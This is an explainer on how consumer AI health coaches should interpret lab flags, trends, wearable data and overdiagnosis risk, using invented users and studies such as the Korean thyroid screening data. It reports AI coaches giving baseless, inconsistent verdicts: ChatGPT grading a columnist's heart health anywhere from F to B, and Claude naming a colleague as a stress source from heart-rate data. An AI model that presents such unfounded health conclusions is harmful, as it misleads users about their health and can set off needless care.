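# How AI health coaches should convey weak evidence and overdiagnosis risk

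## What AI health coaches do, and how a correct finding can harm

An AI health coach is a consumer product that uses a language model to interpret a person's health data and give advice based on it. The data can come from a watch or ring, a blood test, a medical record or the written report of a scan. The advice can range from going to bed earlier to seeing a doctor. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the smart-ring maker Oura offer such products.

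Many people who use these coaches have no symptoms, which changes how their test results should be interpreted. A coach reviewing a healthy person's results often lacks the prior suspicion that leads a doctor to test a sick patient. Some of the coach's findings will be wrong, and others will be correct but still lead to an unnecessary operation. Occasionally a result will be an early sign of serious disease, and a coach designed to reassure would discourage the user from following it up.

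Three invented users serve as test cases. User A is a man of 45 whose thyroid hormone test came back slightly high. User B is a man of 35 whose watch reports an irregular pulse. User C is a woman of 45 whose whole-body MRI shows an 8 mm nodule (a small lump) in her thyroid gland.

### The coaches and their users

Health in ChatGPT has the widest potential reach because it comes with the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing it with a limited group in January 2026 and, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), opened it to US users on 23 July. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, users can connect Apple Health and its Android counterpart Health Connect (which pool data from watches, rings and apps), records from supported US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical, and Function Health, which arranges lab tests for consumers. They can also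 enter their conditions, medications and family history by hand. ChatGPT can then explain a lab result at a tap, compare it with earlier ones, chart trends and summarise what has changed since the last appointment. OpenAI says the feature supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

ChatGPT can send updates without being asked when new records arrive or when it detects a new trend in the wearable data. A health question may therefore now begin because a trend crossed OpenAI's threshold, rather than because the person felt something. ChatGPT can also draw on connected data in any conversation, including one about where to eat. OpenAI allowed this because more than 70% of health conversations in early testing took place outside the dedicated health space.

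Google's Health Coach grew out of the Fitbit app. Google began releasing it worldwide on 19 May at $9.99 a month, starting with owners of Fitbit trackers and Pixel watches (Google, 2026). The coach runs on Google's Gemini model and reads fitness and sleep data, meals, menstrual cycles, location and local weather. In the US it can also read medical records, a feature Thng (2026) announced in March in *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*. Most of its output concerns exercise and rest, such as a weekly plan that adjusts to the user's recovery, but it also summarises medical records and uploaded documents and posts unprompted insights and nudges on the app's Today tab.

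Oura Advisor is a chat assistant in the app for the Oura ring. Oura built it to answer questions about sleep, activity, stress and recovery, and in April 2026 added its own language model for women's health. Members can also link their medical records. *Oura Inc*, a listing by CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a feed of conditions, medications, lab results and allergies that Advisor draws on.

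Oura also sells the blood tests that Advisor then explains. Its *Health Panels* offers 50 biomarkers (mostly measurable substances in the blood), usually for $99, and labels each "in range", "above range", "below range" or "critical". A clinician phones the member about a critical result, but members review all other results themselves and take them to a doctor if needed. So mildly abnormal results, like user A's, are the ones members are most likely to interpret with only the software's help.

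Claude, Anthropic's model, became able to connect to users' health data in January 2026, as Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) reported. Anthropic offered the feature in beta to US subscribers on its Pro and Max plans, who could link Claude to Apple Health, Health Connect, Function Health and HealthEx, a startup that gathers a patient's electronic records in one place. Claude can use Anthropic's *HealthEx* connector to fetch data including lab results, vital signs, medications, immunisations and care plans. It explains test results in plain language, looks for patterns across fitness and health measurements, and drafts questions for appointments. Anthropic has designed Claude to attach disclaimers, admit uncertainty and refer people to professionals.

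The published figures give only a rough idea of how many people use these products. OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week who bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. An earlier report, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), gave a daily figure of more than 40 million. These counts include anyone who asks a question about healthcare, and 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week concern health insurance, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). People who have connected a medical record must be a much smaller group. The nearest thing to a user count for Google's coach is the feedback from more than 500,000 people that Google (2026) mentioned when it brought the product to New Zealand. Anthropic gave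 no figure at launch. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports a January 2026 US survey in which 84% of consumers who use AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini.

Oura's numbers are more reliable because they come from its filing to sell shares. Fierce Healthcare's *Smart ring maker Oura files to go public* (2026) reports, from the filing, that Oura has 5 million paying members, about 72% of them women and about 27% over 45. More than half report at least one chronic condition, so the term "worried well" doesn't describe all of them. For a member with diabetes, a blood sugar reading helps manage a known disease, and much of the argument below applies to it only weakly.

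AI health coaches mostly add an explanation to the raw numbers. In Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026), the physician and columnist David Shaywitz retells the case of a runner whose tracker used to report a heart-rate variability of 60, a measure of how much the gap between heartbeats varies. The number gave him "more stress than clarity", so he now gives his data to Claude and gets a story about his training. An engineer in India gave Claude his heart rate and calendar and asked which colleague was causing him stress, and Claude named the most likely one. But heart rate also rises with coffee, stairs and a late start, so those data can't show who was causing the stress. Users seem content with such answers. In Oura's own survey of 3,655 people who tested Oura Advisor, 83% found it reliable. But users have few ways to tell a reliable explanation from one that only sounds right.

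### What a positive result means

Two numbers describe how well a test separates people who have a condition from people who don't. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Neither is the number that a person holding a positive result wants. That person wants the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who have the condition, and this depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. With $p$ for that frequency:

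$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

Suppose 10,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If 1% of them have the condition, the test flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 90 of the 585 people with a positive result are ill, so the test's positive predictive value is about 15%. If 10,000 people from a group in which 20% have the condition take the same test, such as people whose doctors referred them because of symptoms, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 who are ill and 400 of the 8,000 who are healthy. The positive predictive value is then about 82%. A coach that quotes a test's accuracy to a healthy user without considering how rare the condition is in people like that user will greatly overstate what a positive result means.

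The 495 are false positives, results that signal a condition the person does not have. User B's alert may be one too. An incidental finding is an abnormality that turns up on a test done for another reason, such as a lump in the kidney on a scan for back pain. The term applies more loosely to whole-body MRI, which isn't done to find anything in particular, so anything it shows is unexpected. User C's nodule is an incidental finding. It is real, but it is unclear whether it matters.

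Either kind of result can set off a care cascade, a chain of further tests, visits and treatments. In *Why More Medical Testing Doesn’t Always Make Us Healthier*, the radiologist Davenport (2026) describes how one typically starts. A scan shows a small mass in the kidney or thyroid, and the doctor orders another test to understand it or operates to remove it. Davenport says most of the harm comes from these later steps. The MRI itself hurts nobody, but people act on what it shows because it is "terrifically hard to unsee something".

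### Overdiagnosis and the South Korean thyroid cancers

Overdiagnosis means correctly detecting a condition that would never have caused the person symptoms or death. People often confuse it with a false positive, and the difference affects what a coach can honestly tell someone. More testing can expose a false positive. If a biopsy finds no cancer, for example, the matter ends after some worry and expense. When cancer is overdiagnosed, the biopsy result is correct and every further test confirms it. The mistake is assuming that the cancer will grow and do harm if left alone. Some cancers stay as they are for decades, and others grow so slowly that the person dies of something else first.

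Doctors can't tell which treated patients were overdiagnosed. To be sure, they would have to leave the cancer untreated until the patient died of another cause. If a woman has her thyroid removed for cancer at 45 and is well at 80, the surgery may have saved her life, or it may have left her with a scar and a daily tablet for a cancer that would never have harmed her. Her medical record would look the same in both cases, and she will probably thank the surgeon. Davenport writes of an "illusion" of help, which leads to more testing because overdiagnosed patients are seen as survivors and urge their friends to get tested.

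So researchers infer overdiagnosis from whole populations. If screening catches cancers that would have killed people, diagnoses rise at first and deaths fall later. Deaths don't change if the extra diagnoses are of cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

The clearest example comes from South Korea, where the government started a national screening programme for several cancers in 1999. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the neck as an extra for roughly $30 to $50, and many people had one. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reports that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate. More than 40,000 people received the diagnosis in 2011, but deaths from thyroid cancer held steady at between 300 and 400 a year.

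If the disease itself had become more common, deaths should have risen too, unless treatment improved at just the pace needed to cancel the increase. The parts of the country that screened more people also found more cancer, which is further evidence against a real increase. Screening had many cancers to find, because at least a third of adults carry small papillary thyroid cancers, the most common type. Hardly any of these ever cause trouble. The most persuasive evidence came after a group of Korean doctors publicly warned against the scans in 2014. Ahn and Welch reported the next year that thyroid operations had fallen by about a third, which a real increase in the disease would not explain.

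Nearly everyone with the diagnosis had surgery, and about two thirds had the whole thyroid removed, which means taking hormone tablets for life. Among some 15,000 surgical patients whose insurance claims the researchers cited, 11% developed underactive parathyroid glands, which disrupts the body's calcium levels, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

Screening may have saved some people even though the death rate stayed flat, because a small benefit could be too small to detect among a few hundred deaths a year. But the figures show that most of those 40,000 people did not need the treatment doctors gave them. Davenport, writing for a general audience twelve years later, draws the same lesson for small thyroid and kidney masses: many are cancer, treating them aggressively does not help most people, and doctors keep finding and removing them.

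### Why early detection looks better than it is

Survival counted from the date of diagnosis is a poor guide to whether early detection works, because factors unrelated to treatment can affect it. Companies and patients often cite it as proof, pointing to the percentage of people who were alive five years after a scan caught their cancer early.

A man whose cancer will kill him at 70 regardless of treatment survives three years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal it at 67, and eight if a scan finds it at 62. In a group of such men, scanning would raise five-year survival from zero to 100%, but every one of them would still die at 70, having spent five more years as a patient. This is called lead-time bias, and it occurs because survival is measured from the date of diagnosis.

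Length bias arises because scans are more likely to catch slow-growing cancers. Suppose 100 fast-growing and 100 slow-growing tumours arise each year, and a scan can detect a fast one for one year before it causes symptoms and a slow one for four years. On any given day, 100 fast tumours and 400 slow ones are detectable. If everyone were scanned that day, 80% of the cancers found would be slow, although only half of new tumours are. Patients with scan-detected cancer would then do better than patients diagnosed after symptoms, even if doctors treated neither group. Fast cancers, which are the most worth catching, tend to appear between scans.

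Overdiagnosis is the extreme form of length bias, in which tumours grow so slowly that they never cause symptoms. It can greatly inflate survival rates. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 60 of them die within five years, a survival rate of 40%. If screening adds 300 people with harmless cancers, all of whom are alive after five years, the survival rate rises to 340 out of 400, or 85%, even though the number of deaths is still 60.

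A randomised trial avoids all three distortions by counting from the day people are assigned to a group instead of from diagnosis. It randomly assigns people to screening or no screening, follows everyone in both groups from that day, and compares how many die. No such trial exists for most of what a health coach reads, so a coach that uses survival figures to support an early scan is offering very weak evidence that looks strong.

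### Accuracy, clinical validity and clinical utility

It helps to separate three questions that product pages tend to run together.

- *Is the measurement accurate?* A watch may or may not record the pulse correctly, and a lab may or may not measure the hormone correctly.
- *Does it detect or predict a disease?* This is clinical validity. A perfectly measured number can be unrelated to anything that will happen to the person.
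- *Does acting on it help?* This is clinical utility: whether acting on a measurement leaves people better off than not measuring.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the next is yes. Ultrasound in South Korea was accurate, and the nodules it showed often were cancer, but acting on them left most people worse off. User B's watch may detect an irregular pulse well, but that does not establish whether a brief irregularity in a man of 35 predicts a stroke, or whether treatment would help him. Davenport sets out much the same chain of questions and adds that, to be useful, a result must also change what somebody does.

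The answers also depend on who takes the test. Davenport's example is whole-body MRI, which no medical guideline or society recommends for the general public. The same scan is much more likely to benefit people with a genetic syndrome that causes cancer, because far more of them have a dangerous cancer to find.

Oura presents its panels as a source of early signals that help members "take action before issues arise", and does not call them diagnostic. This is a claim about utility, which is the hardest question to answer. In support, Chris Curry, Oura's clinical director for women's health, says that diet and exercise can change the numbers and that better numbers can help support better health. Large trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs support the second point for LDL cholesterol, but each of the other biomarkers on the panel of fifty needs its own evidence. A coach that treats every out-of-range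 number as something to improve is assuming that changing each one will improve health.

### The case for testing more

Trials have shown that early detection does save lives for some conditions. The National Lung Screening Trial, which enrolled about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers in the US, found in 2011 that yearly low-dose CT scans cut deaths from lung cancer by 20% compared with chest X-rays. Screening for bowel cancer and for high blood pressure also has good evidence behind it. A coach's reminder to a 55-year-old smoker about an overdue lung scan would be more useful than most of what the products above advertise. These screening programmes share three features that a 50-marker panel for any adult with a smart ring lacks: a defined group of people at raised risk, an agreed next step for each result, and testing of the whole sequence before it was offered widely.

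The other argument for coaches is access. Ashley Alexander, who runs health products at OpenAI, told reporters at the July launch that the average US doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and that patients often have to work out the rest alone. Axios reported that some people turn to ChatGPT to diagnose themselves or manage their care when they can't easily see a doctor. For them, the alternative to a coach may be a web search, or nothing. This is a serious point, and critics of consumer testing, who mostly have doctors, can pass over it too quickly. Davenport himself grants that direct-to-consumer testing gives people more say over their health.

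Avoiding doctors can also be dangerous. In July a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill within hours. Whether or not his claim is true, a coach trained only to avoid overdiagnosis would cause more delays like the one he alleges. People with poor access to doctors have the most to gain from a coach, but they are also the least protected from its false alarms. A person with a regular doctor can clear up a false positive with a phone call and a repeat test, while someone without one may worry for months or pay for the whole care cascade out of pocket.

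## Reading a blood test result

User A's "slightly high" result was for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which the pituitary gland releases to make the thyroid produce hormones. The pituitary releases more TSH when the thyroid produces too little, so a high reading can be the first sign of an underactive thyroid. His latest result is 4.8 mIU/L (milli-international units per litre), up from 3.4 in an earlier test, and his lab flagged it because its range ends at 4.6. A coach that compares the two results will find a 41% rise ending outside the range, and could easily write an alarming paragraph about a failing thyroid. It should first check what the flag means, whether 4.8 really differs from 3.4, and whether treatment would help him.

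### What a flag means

To set a reference range, a lab usually tests people who seem healthy and takes the middle 95% of their results. One healthy person in 20 therefore falls outside the range, half of them above it and half below. The limits are also less precise than they look. Timbrell (2024), in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, notes that the standard guideline asks for at least 120 people, and a sample of 120 leaves about three beyond each limit. Labs used to call the reference range the "normal range", a name Timbrell thinks can distress patients needlessly because "normal" may mean healthy, common or harmless.

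On a panel of many tests, the 5% adds up. If the results were independent of one another, a healthy person's chance of at least one flag from $n$ tests would be

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

A healthy person's chance of getting at least one abnormal flag is 64% with 20 tests, 92% with the 50 markers on Oura's panel and 99.4% with 100 tests. Function Health sells more than 100 tests, according to *The rise of commodity care* (Neczypor, 2025). Healthy customers who take 100 tests would get about five flags on average, and only about one in 170 would get none.

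Real test results are correlated, so the percentages above are somewhat too high for a real panel, though the difference is large only when the tests are closely related. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated pairs of results modelled on two iron tests. With independent tests, 9.75% of people would get at least one flag. The figure fell only to about 9.5% when the correlation was 0.3, and to 7.8% when it was 0.8. Between those two correlations, the share of people with both results flagged rose from about 0.5% to 2.2%. Correlation leaves the average number of flags per person unchanged but concentrates them in fewer people. This matters when a coach counts flags, because low haemoglobin, a low red cell count and a low haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) are closer to one finding than to three.

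Wider ranges would produce fewer false flags. Timbrell cites a proposal to use the middle 99.9%, which would cut the chance of at least one false flag in ten tests from 40% to 1%. But wider limits miss more disease, and 120 volunteers are too few to locate the 99.9% limits. Timbrell prefers 95%. A coach can't change the lab's limits, but it can consider how far outside them a result lies. Many lab reports would mark both a TSH of 4.8 and a TSH of 48 as "high", though the two results are very different.

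A result inside the range can mislead too. Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 levels than other groups, but labs have mostly derived their B12 ranges from white people. Timbrell thinks doctors have probably missed B12 deficiency in Black patients as a result. A coach should know which group a range came from before using it to reassure someone.

### Decision limits and "optimal" ranges

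A reference range only describes the results of healthy people, while a decision limit is the level at which there is reason to act. For example, doctors diagnose diabetes at an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) of 6.5% because eye damage from diabetes becomes much more common around that level.

The two kinds of limit can be far apart. Many adults have enough LDL cholesterol to raise their risk of a heart attack, so a range covering the middle 95% would include some people who could benefit from lowering it. For TSH, the treatment level is above the top of the range. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England's health service, advises doctors to consider treating a mildly underactive thyroid once TSH reaches 10 on two tests three months apart. User A's TSH is above his lab's range but less than halfway to that level.

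Some testing companies add an "optimal" range that is narrower than the lab's. This can be reasonable if trials show that people do better within it. Without such evidence, it mostly produces more flags. If each range covered the middle 80% of healthy people, a healthy person taking 20 tests would have four results flagged on average. If the tests were also independent, 99% of healthy people would have at least one flag.

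Specialists have disagreed about the normal range for TSH. The American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists proposed replacing the usual range of 0.3 to 5.0 with 0.4 to 2.5, arguing that the wider range missed many patients with mild thyroid disease, according to Kroll's older commentary, *Is it time to apply biological variation in thyroid screening?* But *Biological variation estimates of thyroid related measurands* (Fernández-Calle, Díaz-Garzón and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average TSH in studies of healthy people ranges from 1.34 to 2.5. An upper limit of 2.5 would therefore flag many people who are close to average.

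Home test kits add another cutoff. Clare Davenport, Richter and colleagues bought 30 kits from shops around Birmingham for *Direct-to-consumer self-tests sold in the UK in 2023* (2025). One was a £10 test that reports only whether TSH is above 5 mIU/L, and User A's result would have been negative.

| Upper limit for TSH (mIU/L) | Where it comes from | A's earlier 3.4 | A's latest 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
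| 2.5 | The narrower range that Kroll describes | High | High |
| 4.6 | A's lab | In range | High |
| 5.0 | The older usual range, and the home kit | In range | In range |
| 10 | NICE's level for considering treatment | Below | Below |

So a coach that calls A's result "abnormal" should say which limit it used. With a home kit, it may not have a number at all. The maker of the TSH kit claims 98% accuracy on the box, but Davenport and colleagues found that none of the 30 kits came with separate figures for how far to trust a positive and a negative result. A coach needs those figures to judge what "positive" means for a healthy user. The researchers also judged that the kits' intended uses went against UK or World Health Organization guidance for 11 of the 19 conditions covered. Thyroid disease was one of them, because the decision to test TSH should depend on the person's symptoms and other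 illnesses.

### Whether the number has really changed

Two tests on the same healthy person rarely agree exactly. Part of the difference comes from the lab, which would get slightly different readings from the same tube of blood. The rest comes from the person, whose hormone levels move around from day to day. Laboratory scientists express both as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the average, and write CVa for the laboratory's variation and CVi for variation within the person. The reference change value combines them into the smallest difference between two results that normal variation is unlikely to explain:

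$$\text{reference change value} = \sqrt{2} \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{CV_a^2 + CV_i^2}$$

The formula includes $\sqrt{2}$ because both results vary, and the 1.96 sets a limit that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. For TSH, with a CVa of 3% and a CVi of 18%, the inner square root is 18.2% and the reference change value is about 51%. User A's rise from 3.4 to 4.8 is 41%, which is below that value, so it may be noise.

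These inputs are well supported. The Biological Variation Database of the EFLM, the European federation of laboratory medicine, is the main reference source. It lists the CVi of TSH as 17.9%, with a confidence interval from 14.7% to 29.3%, as quoted in *Biological variation of thyroid stimulating hormone, free triiodothyronine and free thyroxine* (Yıldız, Özkanay and colleagues, 2025). Even the lowest value in that interval gives a limit of just under 42%, slightly above A's rise, and the highest gives 82%.

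The lab's own variation (CVa) matters much less here. Fernández-Calle and colleagues stress that each lab must use its own CVa. The average across the studies they pooled, many of them decades old, was 6.4%, and using that figure in the formula raises the limit only from 51% to 53%.

They also calculate on a logarithmic scale, with separate limits for rises and falls, because TSH can double or triple but can't fall by more than 100%. They test for a change in one direction only, so they use 1.64 in place of 1.96. Their limits are a rise of 55% or a fall of 36%. Yıldız and colleagues, who took blood from 21 healthy volunteers once a week for five weeks, got 68% for a rise. Across the six studies for which they list limits, theirs included, the limit for a rise runs from 51% to 97%, so A's 41% is below all of them.

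That doesn't prove his thyroid is unchanged. On the logarithmic scale, roughly 9% of people with a stable thyroid would show a rise at least as large as A's between two tests. His result is mildly suspicious, so a coach that dismissed it as noise would also be overclaiming.

The time of day could account for the whole difference between user A's two TSH results. TSH peaks at night and falls to about half that level between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. Fernández-Calle and colleagues describe a study of patients with mildly raised TSH whose median was 5.83 in the morning and 3.79 in the afternoon. The morning figure is 54% higher, a bigger gap than user A's, and about half of these patients would not have been diagnosed if they had been tested only in the afternoon. If A gave his first sample at 3 p.m. and his second at 8 a.m., he can learn very little from comparing them.

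*Within-Person Variation in Serum Thyrotropin Concentrations* (van der Spoel, Roelfsema and van Heemst, 2021) notes that season and ageing also shift TSH. Two year-long studies, one of them in children, found a within-person variation (CVi) of 28% to 29%, which would raise the reference change value to about 80%. A third found only 17%, in a group that included people with thyroid disease. The usual CVi of 18% may well be too low for someone who buys a panel once a year.

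### Comparing people with themselves

User A's coach will probably chart his TSH over time, and many laboratory scientists would approve. TSH varies about half as much within one person as it does between people, so a value that is ordinary for the population can still be unusual for one person. Fernández-Calle and colleagues advise comparing people with their own earlier results when the ratio of within-person to between-person variation is below 0.6.

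A coach can rely too heavily on a person's own past results when judging a new one. In *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) tested personal ranges on nearly 2 billion routine blood test results. Among 1.45 million adult outpatients, ordinary population ranges flagged 29.6% of results as abnormal, while ranges built only from each person's own history flagged 46.8%. The personal flags had almost no relation to who later died. Because they were based on few past results, the personal ranges were too narrow and flagged ordinary variation as abnormal. They could also miss disease, because if someone's kidneys have been failing for years, their past results already reflect the failure.

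The researchers then trained a model, NORMA, to combine a person's history with population data. It flagged 39.1% of results. Of every 100 results that were normal by the population ranges, NORMA flagged 12, while the purely personal ranges flagged 27. The patients NORMA flagged were more likely to die or develop kidney disease, but overall it predicted death no better than the population ranges did (0.752 against 0.758, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study didn't include TSH, and everyone in the outpatient group had at least five earlier results for each marker, which is more than most new users of a coach will have. Still, it is good evidence against letting a coach flag every departure from a user's own baseline.

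Trend alerts, like ordinary flags, produce more false alarms as the number of markers grows. A coach that applies a 95% reference change value to each of 50 markers will, on average, flag two or three changes as real in a person whose health hasn't changed.

### Whether treatment would help user A

If user A's TSH stays high on later tests but his level of free thyroxine, the main hormone the thyroid makes, is normal, he has subclinical hypothyroidism. Yıldız and colleagues cite an estimate that screening would find it in about 10% of healthy adults. The usual treatment is levothyroxine, a tablet that replaces the hormone. It reliably lowers TSH, but that doesn't establish that people feel or live any better.

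The TRUST trial, published in 2017, randomly assigned 737 people aged 65 or over to levothyroxine or a placebo. *Levothyroxine Treatment and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Older People With Subclinical Hypothyroidism* explains that participants needed a TSH between 4.6 and 19.99 on at least two occasions, three months to three years apart. After a year, thyroid symptoms and tiredness were the same in both groups.

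*Effect of Thyroid Hormone Therapy on Fatigability in Older Adults* examined more closely how easily 230 of these participants tired. Average TSH improved with levothyroxine, falling from 6.2 to 3.1, but physical and mental fatigability did not differ detectably between the levothyroxine and placebo groups. TSH also fell in the placebo group, to 5.3. Some fall is expected when people are chosen for their high readings, since unusually high results tend to be followed by lower ones. Someone who had started a supplement that year could easily have credited it with the fall.

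User A would not have qualified for TRUST because he is 20 years too young and only one of his two results was high. The 2019 BMJ Rapid Recommendation is more relevant to a man of his age. Its panel of doctors, researchers and patients drew on 21 trials with about 2,200 participants and made a strong recommendation against thyroid hormones for adults with subclinical hypothyroidism. The panel excluded women who are trying to become pregnant and people with a TSH above 20, and it cautioned that the advice may not apply to people with severe symptoms or to young adults, such as those aged 30 or under. As far as his coach knows, none of these exceptions applies to A. NICE is more willing to treat people with a TSH of 10 or above, but A's 4.8 is below that threshold.

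The panel rated its evidence with GRADE, the most widely used system for judging certainty of evidence, meaning how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one. GRADE has four levels:

- *High:* the true effect is very likely close to the estimate.
- *Moderate:* it is probably close, but could be substantially different.
- *Low:* it may well be substantially different.
- *Very low:* the estimate is little more than a guess.

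Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high certainty rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating for flawed methods, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, signs of unpublished studies, or indirectness, meaning that the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from the ones in question. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

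The BMJ panel rated each outcome separately. It had moderate to high certainty that levothyroxine makes no worthwhile difference to quality of life or symptoms, but low certainty that the drug has little or no effect on heart disease and death. So a coach can tell user A with some confidence that the tablets are unlikely to make him feel better. It has much weaker grounds for telling him what they would do for his heart over the next 30 years. Whether he should repeat the test or see a doctor is a separate decision, but his two results give no reason to treat him now.

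### How certain is the evidence on other markers?

A GRADE rating applies to a claim about what an action does, so even LDL cholesterol, the best-supported number on most panels, has no rating of its own. The claim that statins prevent heart attacks can be rated, and its certainty is high. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants and found that each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cut heart attacks, strokes and artery-opening procedures by about a fifth.

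Evidence can be high-certainty even when the benefit is small. In a later analysis of people at low risk, the same group found that lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L prevented about 11 of these events per 1,000 people over five years. So a coach can be sure that LDL matters and still have little reason to alarm a healthy 30-year-old whose LDL is slightly above the range. The high-certainty rating also doesn't apply to a supplement a user found online, even if it lowers LDL a little.

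Homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, once looked promising too. People with high levels have more heart attacks, and B vitamins lower the level cheaply. But in large randomised trials, lowering homocysteine did not reduce heart attacks. Consumer panels still include it, and Neczypor wonders what comfort a person without symptoms can get from checking it every year.

Sellers of *biological age* tests usually calculate the score from chemical marks on DNA or from a set of blood markers, and present it as a single number of years. *Predictive Biomarkers for Asymptomatic Adults* (Wiedermann, Piccoliori and colleagues, 2026) reports that such scores predict death, hospital admission and chronic disease in large populations, but are poor at predicting which disease. The paper is a narrative review, partly drafted with ChatGPT, so it is more useful as an overview of the field than as a final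 judgement on the evidence. A score that predicts death has clinical validity, but the test is sold on the claim that people who lower their score will live longer, and the certainty for that is very low. Exercise may well both lower the score and lengthen life, but the case for exercise doesn't depend on the score. A coach would also need to know the score's CVa and CVi before congratulating a user on going from 47 to 45.

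Results from consumer *microbiome tests* vary with the company as well as with the customer, because companies use different laboratory methods and have no common standard. Customers post a stool or vaginal sample, usually for $100 to $300, and get back a list of their microbes with advice on food and supplements. One sample report listed 63 vegetables to eat and five to avoid. Hoffmann, Langel and colleagues (2025) found 30 companies selling these tests in *Is the current regulatory framework for direct-to-consumer microbiome-based tests sufficient*.

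Dietary advice based on microbiome or food intolerance tests can be harmful. A paediatric gastroenterologist told Hoffmann and colleagues about patients who developed an eating disorder after cutting out foods because of their test results. There is at best very low-certainty evidence that following these reports improves health. If a user uploads one, the most useful thing a coach can do is ask what symptoms led them to buy the test.

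*Multi-cancer blood tests* look for traces of many cancers at once, mostly in fragments of DNA that tumours shed. The evidence for them is mixed, but better than for the other two. In PATHFINDER 2, a study of Galleri, the best-known of these tests, about six in ten people with a positive result had cancer. Galleri's maker, Grail, presented these results in October 2025. That is a high positive predictive value for screening, but it doesn't measure whether finding the cancers helped anyone.

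The NHS-Galleri trial randomly assigned about 142,000 people in England, aged 50 to 77, to yearly Galleri tests or usual care. Its main aim was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, when they have usually spread. In February 2026, Grail announced that the trial had missed that aim. The company pointed to fewer stage IV diagnoses, which is encouraging but was not the trial's main outcome.

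Even a clear success in the trial would not have shown that the test saves lives. Wiedermann and colleagues warn that a shift towards earlier stages need not mean fewer deaths. The trial's evidence is therefore indirect in GRADE's sense, and the certainty that it supports the claim of saving lives is low at best. The certainty is even lower for users A, B and C, who are all under 50.

In PATHFINDER 2, the test also missed about six in ten of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year. A user with a negative result still needs any bowel, breast or lung screening that is due. A coach that treats a negative result as an all-clear could do more harm than the test itself.

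## Reading wearable data and alerts

A lab measures user A's TSH once or twice a year, on instruments it checks routinely. A watch takes readings all day on a moving wrist and turns many of them into estimates, and its owner replaces it every few years. The watch therefore produces a huge amount of data of very uneven quality, which a coach can easily mistake for strong evidence.

### A failing grade for a man at low risk

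In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, connected ten years of Apple Watch data to ChatGPT's health feature, which was then open only to people on a waiting list. The data included 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity and got an F, as he describes in *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer.

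When Fowler questioned the grade, ChatGPT replied that it was a blunt readout based only on device data and that his medical records would allow a more useful one. He connected the records and got a D. When he repeatedly asked the same question, the grade moved between F and B. Claude gave him a C, and its grades ranged from C to B-minus when he repeated the question.

Fowler's doctor rejected the F and said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who has written hopeful books about AI in medicine, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless".

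ChatGPT made several errors in arriving at the grade. It relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring it takes a treadmill and a mask, and the watch only estimates it. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can run low, by 13% on average. A man with a true value of 40 would typically see about 35, and a coach that treated 35 as accurate could tell him he was unfit when his fitness was average. ChatGPT also stressed heart-rate variability, which Topol considers too fuzzy to be the "main driver" of a verdict. It had Fowler's blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, which doctors use to estimate heart risk, but relied on them too little.

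ChatGPT also mistook the effects of new watches for changes in Fowler's body. It had told him to see his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, but when he asked for a chart of the whole decade, he saw big swings whenever he had bought a new watch. The reference change value used for A's TSH assumes that the same method produced both results, which isn't true when the watch changes. Even without a change of watch, wrist sensors are off by an average of 2 to 5 beats a minute at rest, and by more during exercise and on darker skin, according to *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* (Tudor, Tupu and colleagues, 2026). Apple Health records which device took each reading, so a coach can check for a new watch before it reports a trend.

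The swing from F to B is a different problem, because the data hadn't changed. ChatGPT kept losing track of Fowler's age and sex between conversations, and it sometimes left out recent blood tests that it had access to. A coach needs age and sex to judge VO2 max or heart risk. If the same data can produce any grade from F to B, a user whose grade rises from C to B next month can't conclude that his heart is healthier.

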